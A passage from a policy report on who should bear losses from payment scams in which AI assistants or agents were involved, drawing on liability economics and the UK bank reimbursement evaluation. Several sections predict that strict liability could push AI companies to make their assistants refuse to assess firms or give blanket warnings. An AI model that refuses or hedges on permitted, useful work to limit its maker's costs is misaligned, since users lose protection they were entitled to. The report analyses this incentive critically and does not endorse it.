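False reports are another problem, since a competitor could report an honest firm. A host must either leave a page up or take it down, and taking it down is often safer for the host. An assistant can instead tell the user that it has received an unconfirmed report and suggest checking the regulator's register before paying. Under Australia's law, a company that temporarily blocks a suspected scam has legal protection for up to 28 days while it investigates, provided that it acts reasonably and in good faith.

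Under either system, a bank's notice usually comes after someone has lost money. The victim in Case A may have warned the AI company before paying. If the victim told the assistant that the firm had promised 20 per cent a month and wanted the money that evening, that message gave the company reasonable grounds to suspect a scam. An Australian company's duty to act on scam intelligence begins when it has such grounds, so an AI company subject to that duty would have had them before the payment.

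## How each way of allocating the loss changes behaviour

Whoever bears a loss has a reason to prevent it, so a rule about who pays for scams also affects how many scams succeed. Legal economists have studied this effect in accidents since the 1970s and in payment fraud since the 1980s. Applied to AI assistants, their work suggests that making an AI company pay for every scam its assistant calls safe would make the assistant's answers more careful, but could also lead the company to stop answering such questions.

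### The party that can prevent the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that losses should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented them most cheaply. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed that courts ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of the accident, and to act on the answer. That party would bear the loss even if its decision had been sensible. Under the usual negligence test, the court makes the comparison itself.

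The idea suits Case C quite well, because an AI company can weigh the cost of checking shops' web addresses against the losses from cloned shops, while a shopper buying one pair of boots can't.

The least-cost avoider is harder to identify in Case A. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that the concept is clear only if either party could have prevented the accident alone, with one fixed precaution. The sending bank sees a large payment to a new payee but not what persuaded the customer. The AI company sees the conversation, perhaps including a promise of 20 per cent a month, but not whether the user pays, how much or to which account. The victim knows all of this, but the fraudster has deceived them. In Case B the agent sees both the conversation and the payment, so the company that runs it is a much better candidate for least-cost avoider.

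Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied this kind of reasoning to consumer payments in 1987. Their three principles were to spread losses among many people, put them on whoever can reduce them, and keep the cost of enforcing the rule low. Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* summarises their conclusions. If only the bank can reduce a loss, the bank should bear it even if it was not careless. If the customer can help too, both should bear a part regardless of carelessness, with a low limit on the customer's part.

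Regulation E's $50 tier looks much like what Cooter and Rubin recommend. But they were writing about payments the customer never made, where the customer's main job is to protect the card and report it if it is lost. A victim of APP fraud also decides to pay, so their conclusion doesn't settle how much of the loss the victim should bear.

### Loss spreading and moral hazard

A loss of £10,000 can wipe out a household's savings. The £576.4 million that UK victims lost to authorised transfers in 2025 comes to a little over £10 for each of the country's roughly 55 million adults. Most people would rather pay £10 a year than run a small risk of losing all their savings, which is the case for spreading losses, as banks can do through fees and interest rates. Yang (2025) objects in *Protecting financial consumers from authorized push payment fraud* that customers can't see these charges, which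 makes it hard to judge whether they are fair.

Spreading the loss creates moral hazard. In Shavell's model, victims who expect full compensation take no care. Few real customers expect that. The law professor Ronald Mann, whom Facciolo quotes, gives reasons why people stay careful even when the bank must refund them: reversing a payment is a nuisance, they doubt that the bank will pay, and many don't know their rights.

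An excess also reduces moral hazard, but only partly. A British customer who expects a refund stands to lose £100 whether they send the fake firm £1,000 or £10,000. The excess therefore encourages them to avoid the scam, but not to start with a smaller payment.

### Why part of a loss buys too little care

Suppose a party bears a share s of a loss L. It spends x on care, and the chance of the loss, p(x), falls as it spends more. It will choose the x that makes this total smallest:

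x + s × p(x) × L

A party that bears some of the loss from fraud keeps spending on precautions as long as another £1 reduces its own expected loss by more than £1. If it bears the whole loss, it stops at the level of spending that is best for society. If it bears a quarter, it stops while another £1 would still prevent £4 of expected losses, because £3 of that saving would go to other people.

In an invented example, a check that costs an AI company £2 million a year would stop 400 scams of £10,000 each, saving £4 million.

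| Share of the losses the company bears | What the check saves the company | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| All | £4 million | Buys it and gains £2 million |
| Half | £2 million | Breaks even, so it could go either way |
| A quarter | £1 million | Doesn't buy it |

In the last row, the victims and banks that bear the other three quarters of the loss lose £3 million a year that the check would have saved. They could in principle pay the company to run the check, but the benefit would be spread across dozens of banks and thousands of future victims, none of whom has much reason to organise the deal.

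When several parties split a loss, none of them has the full incentive to prevent it. If two banks and an AI company each bear a third, all three ignore any precaution that prevents less than £3 of losses for each £1 it costs, because whoever paid for it would save less than they spent.

Legislators can get round this in two ways, one of which is to set a standard of care. If the law requires the £2 million check and makes a company that skips it pay the full £4 million, the company will buy the check. Victims bear any remaining losses, so they also have a full incentive to be careful. Shavell shows that this gives both sides the right incentives as long as the court sets the standards correctly.

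The other way to give a company the full incentive to prevent fraud is to fine it. A company that bears a quarter of each £10,000 loss could pay the state another £7,500 per scam. In the purest version, which Shavell mentions in a footnote, the injurer pays the state for the whole harm and the victim gets nothing. Both then bear the full loss, but this would be hard to defend to someone who has just lost their savings.

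### If the victim bears everything

This is roughly the American rule for APP fraud such as Case A (Greene, 2024, *Collaborating across the Payments Supply Chain to Fight APP Fraud*).

When victims bear the loss, they have the strongest reason to be careful, but many can't judge the risk. Public Citizen's *Should banks bear the burden of Zelle scams?* applies the least-cost avoider test and notes that consumers can protect themselves by being extremely careful, a standard that even fairly careful people may not meet. Someone who asks an assistant about an investment firm is trying to be careful, but in Case A this doesn't help.

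Banks have a weaker reason to act. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026), a study of online posts about scams on older people, quotes the child of a woman in her eighties who had wired cash to a fraudster as complaining that "no one stopped her or even questioned her". People post about the cases that went badly, so such posts don't show how often banks ask questions. But under this rule a bank loses nothing if it asks no questions, and it annoys its customers if it asks too many. The receiving bank has even less reason to act, because the victim isn't its customer. Dresner, who writes a newsletter on payments, says that American receiving banks had "limited incentive" to respond promptly to other banks' fraud complaints until new rules gave them a role in monitoring payments.

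AI companies could still compete on accuracy if users could tell which assistants were accurate. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) describes restaurant customers who know the average risk of food poisoning but not the risk at each restaurant. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more, so none spends enough. Users of AI assistants are in much the same position. Podqi's audit found large differences in how often assistants suggested risky shops, but few shoppers will have seen the results. Regular published tests would help, although people also choose an assistant for many other reasons.

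Fraudsters do best under this rule, particularly if they persuade victims to send the money themselves.

### If banks bear everything

When banks must reimburse victims, they gain from every scam they stop. In *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), the UK's Payment Systems Regulator expected reimbursement to strengthen the incentives of both the sending and receiving banks to detect fraud, and relied on an excess and a maximum refund to keep customers cautious.

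To stop fraud, banks can question a customer, hold or refuse a payment, or close an account. These measures also affect honest customers. A bank that bears the whole loss will hold too many payments if it ignores the inconvenience to them, but customers whose rent is held up can move to another bank, which limits how many payments it will hold.

Victims may take less care, and some people will invent losses. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reports that false claims' share of fraud dollars in its survey about doubled in a year, but only to 4.5 per cent. Fraudsters can also move to payments the rule doesn't cover (displacement).

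This rule gives an AI company no reason to improve its answers, because the banks pay for its mistakes. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), a note by the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that banks may unwittingly pay for the mistakes of AI agents. That would be tolerable if banks could reduce those mistakes, but a bank can't retrain another company's assistant and may never learn that the customer consulted one.

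### If the AI company pays for every scam it clears

A big advantage of strict liability for something as complicated as an AI assistant is that a court doesn't have to decide how the company should have built it. The court needs to establish only that the assistant vouched for the fraudulent firm and that the victim lost money as a result. Because the company pays for these losses, it has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including ones that no judge would think of.

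In 1980, Shavell distinguished between care and activity. Strict liability encourages drivers both to drive more carefully and to drive less, which is desirable if driving is dangerous to pedestrians and the driver gets all the benefit. For an AI company, care means judging firms accurately, and activity means being willing to judge them at all. Strict liability would discourage this activity too, which is a problem because it protects people and the company gets almost none of the benefit.

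In the earlier example of 1,000 people considering fraudulent firms, 120 pay without an assistant and 57 pay with one, including 30 whom the assistant wrongly reassured. The table shows the company's options if each payment is £10,000 and the company must refund those 30 people.

| What the company does | People who pay | Total lost | Company's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each firm as well as it can | 57 | £570,000 | £300,000 |
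| Refuses to judge any firm | 120 | £1,200,000 | £0 |
| Warns about every firm, and users keep listening | 30 | £300,000 | £0 |
| Warns about every firm, and users stop listening | 120 | £1,200,000 | £0 |

By judging firms, the assistant saves its users £630,000, but the company owes £300,000 as a result. The company would still owe £180,000 if a court charged it only for the 18 payments the assistant caused. If the assistant refuses to judge any firm, the company owes nothing, but users lose more than twice as much.

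As long as the company keeps answering, its incentive to be accurate is about right. Giving a user a correct warning instead of false reassurance saves the company £3,000 on average and reduces total losses by £2,700. But the company does not have the right incentive to answer at all.

The table leaves out honest firms, which makes warning about everything look like the best option in the third row. If 1 in 100 firms that users ask about is a fraud, the assistant would warn people off 99 honest firms for each fraudulent one. Users would soon learn to ignore its warnings, which leads to the fourth row.

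A company might end up warning users about even the average firm without planning to. Wrongly clearing a fraud costs it £3,000 on average, because 30 per cent of reassured users pay £10,000. If an unnecessary warning costs it £1 by annoying users, it does better to warn whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 3,000. The average firm in this example is 30 times as likely as that to be a fraud. An honest firm that loses business might sue, but a vague "be careful" is hard to sue over.

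Some extra caution would be welcome. "I can't verify this firm, so check the regulator's register" is much better than false reassurance, and is often the right answer. It becomes harmful when the assistant could have recognised the firm as a fraud, because a specific warning would have stopped more people. AI companies have not yet had to pay for scams, so how they would respond is a prediction from theory. But a refusal saves the company money immediately and takes only a few lines of instructions to the model.

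A paid service could cope better. In the example, 1,000 questions about frauds would come with 99,000 about honest firms, so the £300,000 bill works out at £3 a question. That would be worth paying, because a user's average loss, counting the refunds, would fall from £12 a question without the assistant to £2.70 with it. But the service would in effect be insurance, and people with the most doubtful investments would be keenest to buy it, which would push up the price. Users of a general chatbot that is otherwise free would be unlikely to pay £3 a question.

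If an assistant's approval came with a guarantee, users would also have a reason to leave out the suspicious parts of their story, because they would be more likely to get approval and would then be covered. A fraudster could invent a firm and have an accomplice ask the assistant about it, pay it, and claim the loss from the AI company. The AI company doesn't see the payment, so it would need the banks' help to catch this. Fraudsters could also steer victims to assistants that the law can't reach, including models that people run on their own computers.

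These problems are smaller in the other two cases. In Case B, if the agent refuses to pay a new firm, the user can still make the payment themselves, and the company sees the payment it is responsible for. In Case C, a company that earns commission or advertising revenue from shopping would lose money by refusing to recommend shops, so it has a reason to keep recommending them and to do it well.

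### If the AI company pays only when it was careless

A company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the scams that still get through, so it has no reason to refuse to judge whether firms are legitimate. Shavell counts this lack of liability as a weakness of fault-based rules, because careful drivers who never pay for accidents will drive too much. But it is an advantage for an assistant that prevents more losses than it causes. Victims also have a reason to be careful, because they bear the loss whenever the company met the standard.

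The effect on companies then depends on the standard of care. The court has to compare what the company did with what a good company would have done, and it will miss precautions it can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI company, it might be how much effort went into testing the assistant on scams in Polish or Urdu. If the standard is too low, companies can meet it and do no more, and if it is too high, the refusals return.

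Proving carelessness is also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for each dollar that victims receive. When losses are small, the cost of suing can remove the injurer's incentive to take care. In his example, a harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which would cut the risk to 1 per cent. If a lawsuit costs 200, nobody sues over 100, so the injurer doesn't spend the 1 and the harm happens every time. If victims could be relied on to sue, the expected cost, including legal costs, would fall from 100 to 4. Case C, with £180 at stake, has the same structure, so someone other than the shopper would have to enforce the standard.

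A fault-based rule also affects what companies write down. The lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau say in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that records of a bank's AI fraud alerts may affect disputes over what the bank knew before it released a payment. An AI company that tests its assistant on fake firms creates the same kind of evidence against itself. Unless the standard requires testing, a cautious legal department might prefer that the company not test.

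In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors could assign some of the fault to the AI system, which can't pay anyone. When one juror had to divide the fault among only the people and companies that could pay, the victim's share rose by 15 percentage points to 25 per cent. This is only one participant, but it shows how a juror who blames the AI can end up making the victim bear more of the loss.

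In a scam the fraudster usually can't pay either. According to the same study, American courts that reallocate an uncollectable share generally do so in proportion to fault. Suppose a jury puts 60 per cent of a $10,000 loss on the fraudster, 30 per cent on the AI company and 10 per cent on the victim. The company pays $7,500 with reallocation and $3,000 without it, and the victim bears the rest. By the same formula, a company that expects to pay 30 per cent will skip many precautions that it would take at 75 per cent.

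### If everyone bears a fixed share

Fixed shares are predictable, and they are cheap to apply because nobody has to prove carelessness. A bank can settle thousands of claims with an AI company in one monthly payment, which makes even Case C worth claiming. The UK already divides refunds equally between the sending and receiving banks. NCLC (2025) recommended a similar split for the United States in testimony to Congress, arguing that banks would do more to protect consumers if they shared the liability.

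The payments industry wants the platforms where scams begin to share the losses. The Payments Association's *The new origin of authorised push payment (APP) fraud* argues that platforms' small share of the losses allows scam advertising to persist. The association's members would pay less if others paid more, but the formula supports the argument. A platform or AI company that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to buy even the cheapest checks, and a small share would get it to buy at least those.

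Making an AI company bear part of the loss weakens the incentive of everyone else who shares it to prevent fraud. If two banks each bear half and a new rule moves them to 40 per cent so that an AI company can bear 20, each bank will skip some checks that it would have paid for before. The change is worthwhile only if the AI company can take much better precautions than the ones the banks give up. It would not be worthwhile for scams in which no assistant played any part, so the AI company's share should depend on evidence that the victim consulted an assistant.

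Fixed shares also reduce the refusal problem without solving it. At 20 per cent, the company in the earlier example owes £60,000 rather than £300,000 for judging firms, but refusing still costs it nothing. Fraudsters would look for whichever bank or assistant checks least, which would probably be one of those with the smallest share of the loss.

### The argument over liability without fault

Critics of no-fault liability object that it is unfair. Singleton, in a November 2026 article for the Cato Institute, argues that consumer protection laws should protect people from bad actors, and urges caution about making faultless banks pay. Pape (2026), in *GOP fraud plan*, reports that the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee supported letting banks release funds more slowly but declined to make them bear losses from authorised scams.

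The usual reply is that leaving the loss with the victim also makes someone pay who did nothing wrong. Once the fraudster has gone, every rule makes an innocent party pay unless someone was careless. The choice then depends on which party can best prevent the next loss or absorb this one. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts are wrong to reserve strict liability for unusual activities. On that view, payments and chatbots should not be exempt just because they are everyday services.

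The banking industry's answer is different. An article on Open Banker, a newsletter on financial policy, says that Regulation E already puts liability on the party best placed to prevent the harm. That is roughly true of stolen cards but much less convincing for scams. Liability under Regulation E depends on who gave the instruction, yet a customer who reads a passcode to an impostor is no harder for the bank to protect than one who sends the impostor money.

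The critics' main economic argument against making banks bear fraud losses is moral hazard. *Zelle and the Art of Combating Digital Scams* (2025), an advocacy paper from the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, says customers will be less attentive if banks bear all the risk. Defenders point to the small fixed amounts customers must bear. *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*, from the newsletter Bits about Money, describes the $50 limit as a sort of deductible, and Levitin's *Private Disordering* (2011) defends the federal caps on what cardholders can lose.

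Theory alone can't settle whether refunds reduce scam losses overall, because that depends on how much more careless they make customers and how many more scams banks can stop. If refunds made customers careless enough to raise losses by 10 per cent, banks would have to stop 1 scam in every 11 to bring losses back to where they started, and more than that to cover the cost of their checks. If banks can stop 1 in 5, the added carelessness matters little. The UK's refund rules, in force since October 2024, give some evidence on both.

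The critics' argument about access to services is stronger. Four American banking associations opposed a bill that would have extended refunds to cover scams, according to Banking Exchange's *Banking Associations Criticize New Legislation for Financial Scams*. They said it would encourage scams and that banks, especially small community banks, might have to limit who could open an account. People whom fraudsters target repeatedly would be the most likely to lose their accounts, though they need a bank as much as anyone does.

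The same objection is stronger for AI companies. A bank that turns away a customer loses that customer's deposits and fees, but an AI company can tell its assistant to stop judging investment firms and still keep the user, who can ask it for recipes and help with spreadsheets. The company loses only the part of the service that was costing it money.

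## What happened when UK banks had to reimburse victims

In the year after UK banks had to start reimbursing victims of APP fraud, the value of that fraud fell by about a fifth and victims got back a larger share of what they lost. These results come from a July 2026 evaluation by Frontier Economics, which is the most direct evidence available on what happens when a rule moves scam losses from victims to firms. Its main weakness is that it had no unaffected banks for comparison, because the rule applied to every bank from the same day in October 2024. The regulator that wrote the rule also commissioned the evaluation.

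### How the evaluation worked

The regulator used its legal powers to require data from 23 payment firms, which together handle about 95 per cent of Faster Payments. The firms reported monthly figures for scam payments, claims and refunds from April 2023 to September 2025. The evaluators also received 15 replies to a voluntary survey and held 25 interviews, including 11 with payment firms and four with consumer groups.

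The evaluators dated each scam by when the victim paid, because a claim that a bank closes in 2025 may concern a payment made before the rule began. This method undercounts recent scams, since some victims haven't noticed them yet. To make periods comparable, the evaluators counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which covered 80 per cent of the reported value in 2023. Investment scams often take longer to come to light, so the evaluation provides the least evidence on the type of fraud in Case A.

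The baseline was April to December 2023. The evaluators treated the next nine months separately because banks were already preparing for the rule, whose final details came out in December 2023. Losses peak every summer, and summer takes up more of the nine-month baseline than of the full year it was compared with. Comparing averages would therefore exaggerate the fall in losses, so the evaluators used a regression that adjusted for June to September.

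### How much fraud fell

By this method, losses fell by £6.1 million a month, or 21 per cent, which is about £73 million a year. The result doesn't depend much on the evaluators' choices. Starting the preparation period three months earlier gives a fall of £7 million a month, starting it three months later gives £5.5 million, and leaving out the summer adjustment gives £7.7 million. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million people sent.

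The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but by June 2025 it had risen to 44,600, above its 2023 peak. Most of that increase came from low-value scams, such as sales of goods that never arrive. Some banks said that once they tightened checks on large payments, fraudsters began asking victims for several small ones.

The regression shows that fraud fell but not why. A law that lets banks hold suspicious payments for longer took effect about three weeks after the reimbursement rule. Name checks also spread to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, though the largest banks already had them. But without the rule, fraud might have grown as more payments moved online and criminals got better tools, in which case the rule prevented more than £73 million a year.

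The Payment Systems Regulator attributed the whole fall in fraud to its policy when it announced the results. Frontier Economics, which evaluated the policy, concluded only that the rule caused at least part of the fall. Frontier had considered using another country as a comparison but thought none was similar enough, so it looked at whether fraud fell most at the banks whose incentives had changed most.

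### The banks whose incentives changed most

Before October 2024, many large banks refunded customers under a voluntary code. In 2023, these banks refunded 68 per cent of the money their customers lost, and most other firms refunded far less. Hardly any bank paid when it had received the stolen money. The mandatory rule therefore gave firms outside the code a new reason to protect their customers, and gave nearly every firm a new reason to look for criminals among its customers.

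Fraud rates fell most at the firms where they had been highest. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. The five with the highest rates of outgoing fraud cut them by 43 to 88 per cent, while results at the five with the lowest ranged from a 36 per cent cut to a 64 per cent increase.

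Some of this would probably have happened anyway. A firm that has an unusually bad year tends to have a more normal one next, especially if a few large scams caused the bad year. But that can't easily explain why incoming fraud fell as a share of payments at 17 of the 19 firms for which Frontier Economics had figures.

Interviews support the link to the rule. One firm outside the code expected its annual losses to rise from a small sum to between £15 million and £20 million. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm introduced new detection models and a system for holding suspicious payments. Its losses were about half the forecast. A large bank in the code said it had already planned most of its work on outgoing payments, but that having to pay half of each refund strengthened the case for finding money mules. These are the firms' own accounts, given to evaluators working for their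 regulator, but a bank that wanted a weaker rule would have had little reason to say this one worked.

In theory, a firm that bears only half of a loss will take too few precautions. But the receiving banks' response shows that raising a firm's share from nothing to half can make a large difference.

### Why UK Finance reported a rise

UK Finance reported that APP losses rose 19 per cent in 2025, from £484 million to £576 million. It counts claims when banks close them, so its 2025 total includes older scams. Refundee, a claims company, told the evaluators that its investment cases took 18 months on average to come to light. If that delay is typical, many of the investment losses in the 2025 figures would date from before the rule.

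This delay explains only some of the difference. When Frontier Economics left investment scams out of UK Finance's figures, claims were still 21 per cent higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Frontier's own data showed a 20 per cent rise when sorted by the date of the claim. It is still unclear why claims rose by a fifth while losses, dated by payment, fell by a fifth. Slow reporting of romance scams may be one reason. More victims may also now report a scam after six months, which would make the measured fall larger than the real one. The £73 million is best treated as a good estimate of the fall in losses to scams that victims noticed quickly.

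The 18-month figure is also a problem for victims in Case A, who have only 13 months to claim. Refundee's clients may have had unusually long or complicated cases, but many people in their position would miss that deadline.

### How much victims got back

Published figures for the share of losses that banks reimburse range from 64 to 97 per cent, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Published by | What it measures |
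|---|---|---|
| 65%, up from 54% before the rule | Frontier Economics | Refunds as a share of all confirmed scam losses sent through Faster Payments, including many that the rule doesn't cover |
| 64% | UK Finance | Money returned as a share of all APP losses by individuals in 2025 |
| 88% | The regulator's dashboard | Refunds as a share of losses in claims that banks accepted as reimbursable |
| 97% | The Payment Systems Regulator, in July 2026 | Reimbursement of claims within the rule, with no explanation of why it differs from 88% |

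If banks refund 88 per cent of the losses they accept but only 65 per cent of all losses, about a quarter of the money lost must be in claims they turned down or the rule doesn't cover. For someone who has just lost money and doesn't know whether the rule applies, 65 per cent is a better guide than 88 per cent, which covers only accepted claims.

The share of losses refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent overall, but it varied widely between firms. Banks that had followed the voluntary code went from refunding 64 per cent of losses to 73 per cent, and the others went from 16 to 35 per cent. Individual firms in the code ranged from 48 to 94 per cent and the others from 21 to 45 per cent, though some of the gap reflects the different scams their customers fall for.

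### Careless customers and false claims

The evaluators found no evidence that refunds had made customers careless, which critics had predicted, but they had few ways to detect it. Banks rejected only a small share of claims for lack of caution, but this is weak evidence because nobody had recorded such cases before the rule. The share of claims from repeat claimants was already rising before October 2024 and did not rise faster afterwards.

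Few customers knew enough about the rule to take more risks because of it. In a January 2025 survey of 1,509 people, only 24 per cent had heard of it, and about half of recent victims had not tried to get their money back. This may change as more people are refunded, since 53 per cent of people who had been refunded before were confident of being refunded in future, compared with 25 per cent of those who had never been defrauded.

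Several banks expected customers to become careless first with small purchases. One told the evaluators that customers no longer had any reason to check a stranger selling expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace. Purchase scams did become more common, but fraudsters also had a reason to prefer them, because banks find small one-off payments very hard to stop. One firm called prevention "almost non-existent". Many customers still have a reason to be careful with small sums, since a bank that deducts the £100 excess refunds nothing on a £90 purchase.

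The 21 per cent fall already includes the effect of any extra carelessness by customers. If they did become less careful, the banks' new checks more than made up for it, at least in money terms.

Confirmed false claims made up only 0.5 per cent of claims by value. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter after the rule began, and their value rose from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. The whole increase was at medium-sized and large firms outside the old code. Banks say they can't investigate properly in five business days, so they pay some claims they doubt. Consumer groups reply that banks can pause that deadline, and that a bank that doesn't may lack strong grounds for suspicion.

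### Fraud that moved elsewhere

Losses on payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, had been stable for several years but rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, while cases rose from 3,200 to 11,900. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, displacement offset just over half of the £73 million fall. The rule probably caused only part of the increase, and the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the £39 million is based on when people claimed and the £73 million on when they paid.

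The crypto figures are harder to interpret. Estimated losses on payments to crypto exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million over the same period, but they were already climbing before the regulator settled the rule, and they dipped slightly after it took effect. Many banks also include these payments in their scam data, so the £73 million fall already reflects much of the increase.

Scam payments between two accounts at the same bank, which also fall outside the rule, rose from under 2,000 cases a year to nearly 18,000, mostly for small amounts. Unauthorised fraud barely changed, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025.

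Most interviewees thought that criminals had changed tactics. One compared fraud to a balloon that bulges elsewhere when squeezed. Banks disagreed about whether their own efforts had contributed to this. Many said that better monitoring had helped against every kind of fraud, but some smaller firms said they had moved staff from other work to deal with APP scams.

### Costs and benefits

The banks' total refund bill did not change. Refunding a larger share of losses cost them £39 million a year, but they saved the same amount because there was less fraud to refund. Victims gained the full £73 million, made up of £39 million in higher refunds and £34 million in losses they would otherwise have borne.

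The banks also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting to the regulator. This is a rough estimate, which Frontier Economics scaled up from the replies of 17 firms. Where a firm couldn't say how much of its spending was due to the rule, Frontier assumed 50 per cent for the low estimate and 80 per cent for the high one.

| What is counted | Net benefit per year |
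|---|---|
| Measured fall in fraud, minus banks' extra costs | £17 million to £29 million |
| The same, plus an assumed £18 million fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | £35 million to £47 million |
| The same, minus all the growth in international scams | −£4 million to £8 million |

The last row counts all the growth in scams abroad as a cost of the rule, so it is a deliberately harsh test. Even so, it leaves out the inconvenience to honest customers whose payments banks delay or question, which the regulator had earlier estimated at £6 million to £25 million a year. Banks couldn't supply data on how many genuine payments they had held up. The table also leaves out the distress that victims avoid when a scam fails, and any growth in fraud that the rule prevented. On these figures, the rule's benefits may have exceeded its costs in its first year, but not by much. It is clearer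 that the rule moved losses away from victims without increasing the total.

The effect on firms varied widely. One paid £18 million a year more in refunds, while another paid £14 million less. At three firms, refunds grew by more than 1 per cent of revenue. The Payment Systems Regulator said there was no evidence of firms leaving the market, but the evaluators mention that Tred, a small financial technology company, closed in early 2025 and named the rule as a main reason.

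### The case that the scheme only pays refunds

Some in the payments industry say that the scheme compensates victims without stopping scams. In Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (February 2026), Silvija Krupena of the consultancy RedCompass Labs says that mandatory reimbursement "has not reduced fraud itself" and that criminals are still getting away with the money, and warns that firms may rely on refunds instead of investing in prevention.

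The evaluation, published five months later, contradicts much of this. By the evaluators' measure, losses fell, and most of the banks' extra spending went on detecting and preventing fraud. But Krupena is right that criminals usually keep what they take. Receiving banks returned only 16 per cent of the value of claims, so refunds come mainly from the banks' own funds.

More recent figures also give the critics some support. Banks refunded £173 million in the first year, according to Payment Expert, and the regulator's total had reached £316 million by March 2026. Banks therefore refunded £143 million in the latest six months, or nearly £24 million a month, up from about £20 million a month in the summer of 2025. Some increase was inevitable, because the rule covers only payments made since October 2024 and some scams take a long time to produce claims. But UK Finance also reported a 22 per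 cent rise in authorised losses for the first half of 2026. As time passes, fewer new claims can date from before the rule, so reporting delays explain less of each increase. Scams may therefore be growing again, but nobody has yet repeated the evaluators' analysis by payment date with the 2026 data.

Banks and others also complained to Frontier Economics that the rule puts the whole burden on payment firms rather than sharing it with the companies through which fraudsters find their victims. In the regulator's figures, which the evaluation cites, online platforms account for 69 per cent of cases but only 30 per cent of losses, about the same share of losses as phone calls and texts (31 per cent). The evaluators did not test whether making those companies contribute would reduce fraud, because comparing the rule with alternatives was outside their remit.

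### What carries over to AI companies

Receiving banks are the closest parallel to an AI company. The victims were not their customers, and the banks paid almost nothing for these scams until the rule made them bear half the losses. Scam payments into their accounts then fell sharply. An AI company that had to bear part of the loss might also put more effort into prevention, but it lacks two things the banks had.

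First, banks can delay a payment. Half of the 12 firms outside the old code introduced or changed payment delays, and specialist staff sometimes spent hours on the phone persuading a customer that an investment or a romance was fake. In Case A, the AI company can only give a better answer, but in Case B its agent could pause before sending money to someone new.

Second, banks already knew what their customers were losing. The firm that forecast losses of up to £20 million could do so because scam reports to a bank include the amount, the date and the account that received the money. It could then see whether its new checks were working. An AI company has the conversations but doesn't know which ones ended in a loss, so it can't estimate its bill or tell whether a change to the assistant has prevented any scams. Banks would have to ask victims whether they had consulted an assistant and pass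 the answers on to the AI company. Banks have struggled to share fraud data even with one another, and efforts to make them do so have stalled.

The evaluation also can't show whether an AI company would respond to a similar rule by making its assistant refuse to answer. Faster Payments grew by 12 per cent in the rule's first year, but a bank can hardly offer a current account without transfers. The closest banks came to refusing was when some blocked or restricted payments to crypto exchanges, because they couldn't tell good exchanges from bad ones or were unsure who would have to pay.

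If a rule for AI companies began now, even a before-and-after comparison would be difficult because there would be no baseline. The evaluators had monthly scam figures for the 18 months before the UK bank rule took effect, but nobody has such figures for payments that people made after an assistant had reassured them.

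## Designing a rule that includes AI companies

No country appears to make AI companies share scam losses yet, so a legislator who wants them to would have to write most of the rule from scratch. The UK's reimbursement scheme is a useful starting point because it refunds victims quickly and divides the cost between two firms. Adding an AI company as a third would mean deciding when it should pay, how much, and what evidence it must hand over.

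### What the interested parties want

The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that Bill Demchak, chief executive of the US bank PNC, says technology companies are treating people's money like a toy and that AI developers must bear responsibility when transactions go wrong. He was talking about agents that make payments, as in Case B, so we can't infer his view on bad advice.

Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is ultimately liable for the payments they authorise. The bank also thinks a person should approve money leaving an account. Banks have a commercial reason to be cautious, because agents could move customers' idle savings to accounts that pay more interest.

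The Consumer Bankers Association wants private network rules, like those of the card networks, that would bind AI developers as well as banks and merchants. *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI* says the association's white paper "does not call for immediate new regulation", but in December 2025 the association urged a congressional committee to apply existing financial rules to firms that aren't banks. The white paper does not cover Case A because its definition of agentic AI excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

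Consumer NZ argues that Google is responsible for what its AI tells people. It wants New Zealand to require banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to act against scams, and to set out their liability if they fail. It doesn't say how they should divide a loss, or whether a standalone chatbot would count as a platform. When the group showed Google the AI Overview that had vouched for a scam email, the company replied that most overviews are helpful and that it uses mistakes to improve them, but didn't address who should pay.

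Other proposals are mainly about banks. In the US, the NCLC has recommended splitting losses between the sending and receiving banks. UK Finance wants technology companies to help pay for fraud, which could include AI companies. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator plans only to collect data on where scams begin. HM Treasury has asked how the law should treat payments made by agents but has not proposed who should bear the losses. PYMNTS reports that American regulators are looking at banks' terms on agents, which again concerns Case B.

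### Who pays the victim first

The sending bank is the best choice to handle the victim's claim. It knows who the victim is, how much they lost and where the money went, and British banks already settle most claims in five business days. An AI company has none of this information and may know a free user only by an email address. Customers will probably go to their bank anyway. The Consumer Bankers Association expects many people to seek compensation there when an agent makes a mistake. Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026), which includes an interview with the association's head of policy, Kelvin Chen, concludes that the gap in the rules "sits with the bank, not the customer".

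If each firm instead paid its own share directly, the victim in Case A would have to pursue three claims, perhaps one of them abroad, and a British victim would be worse off than now.

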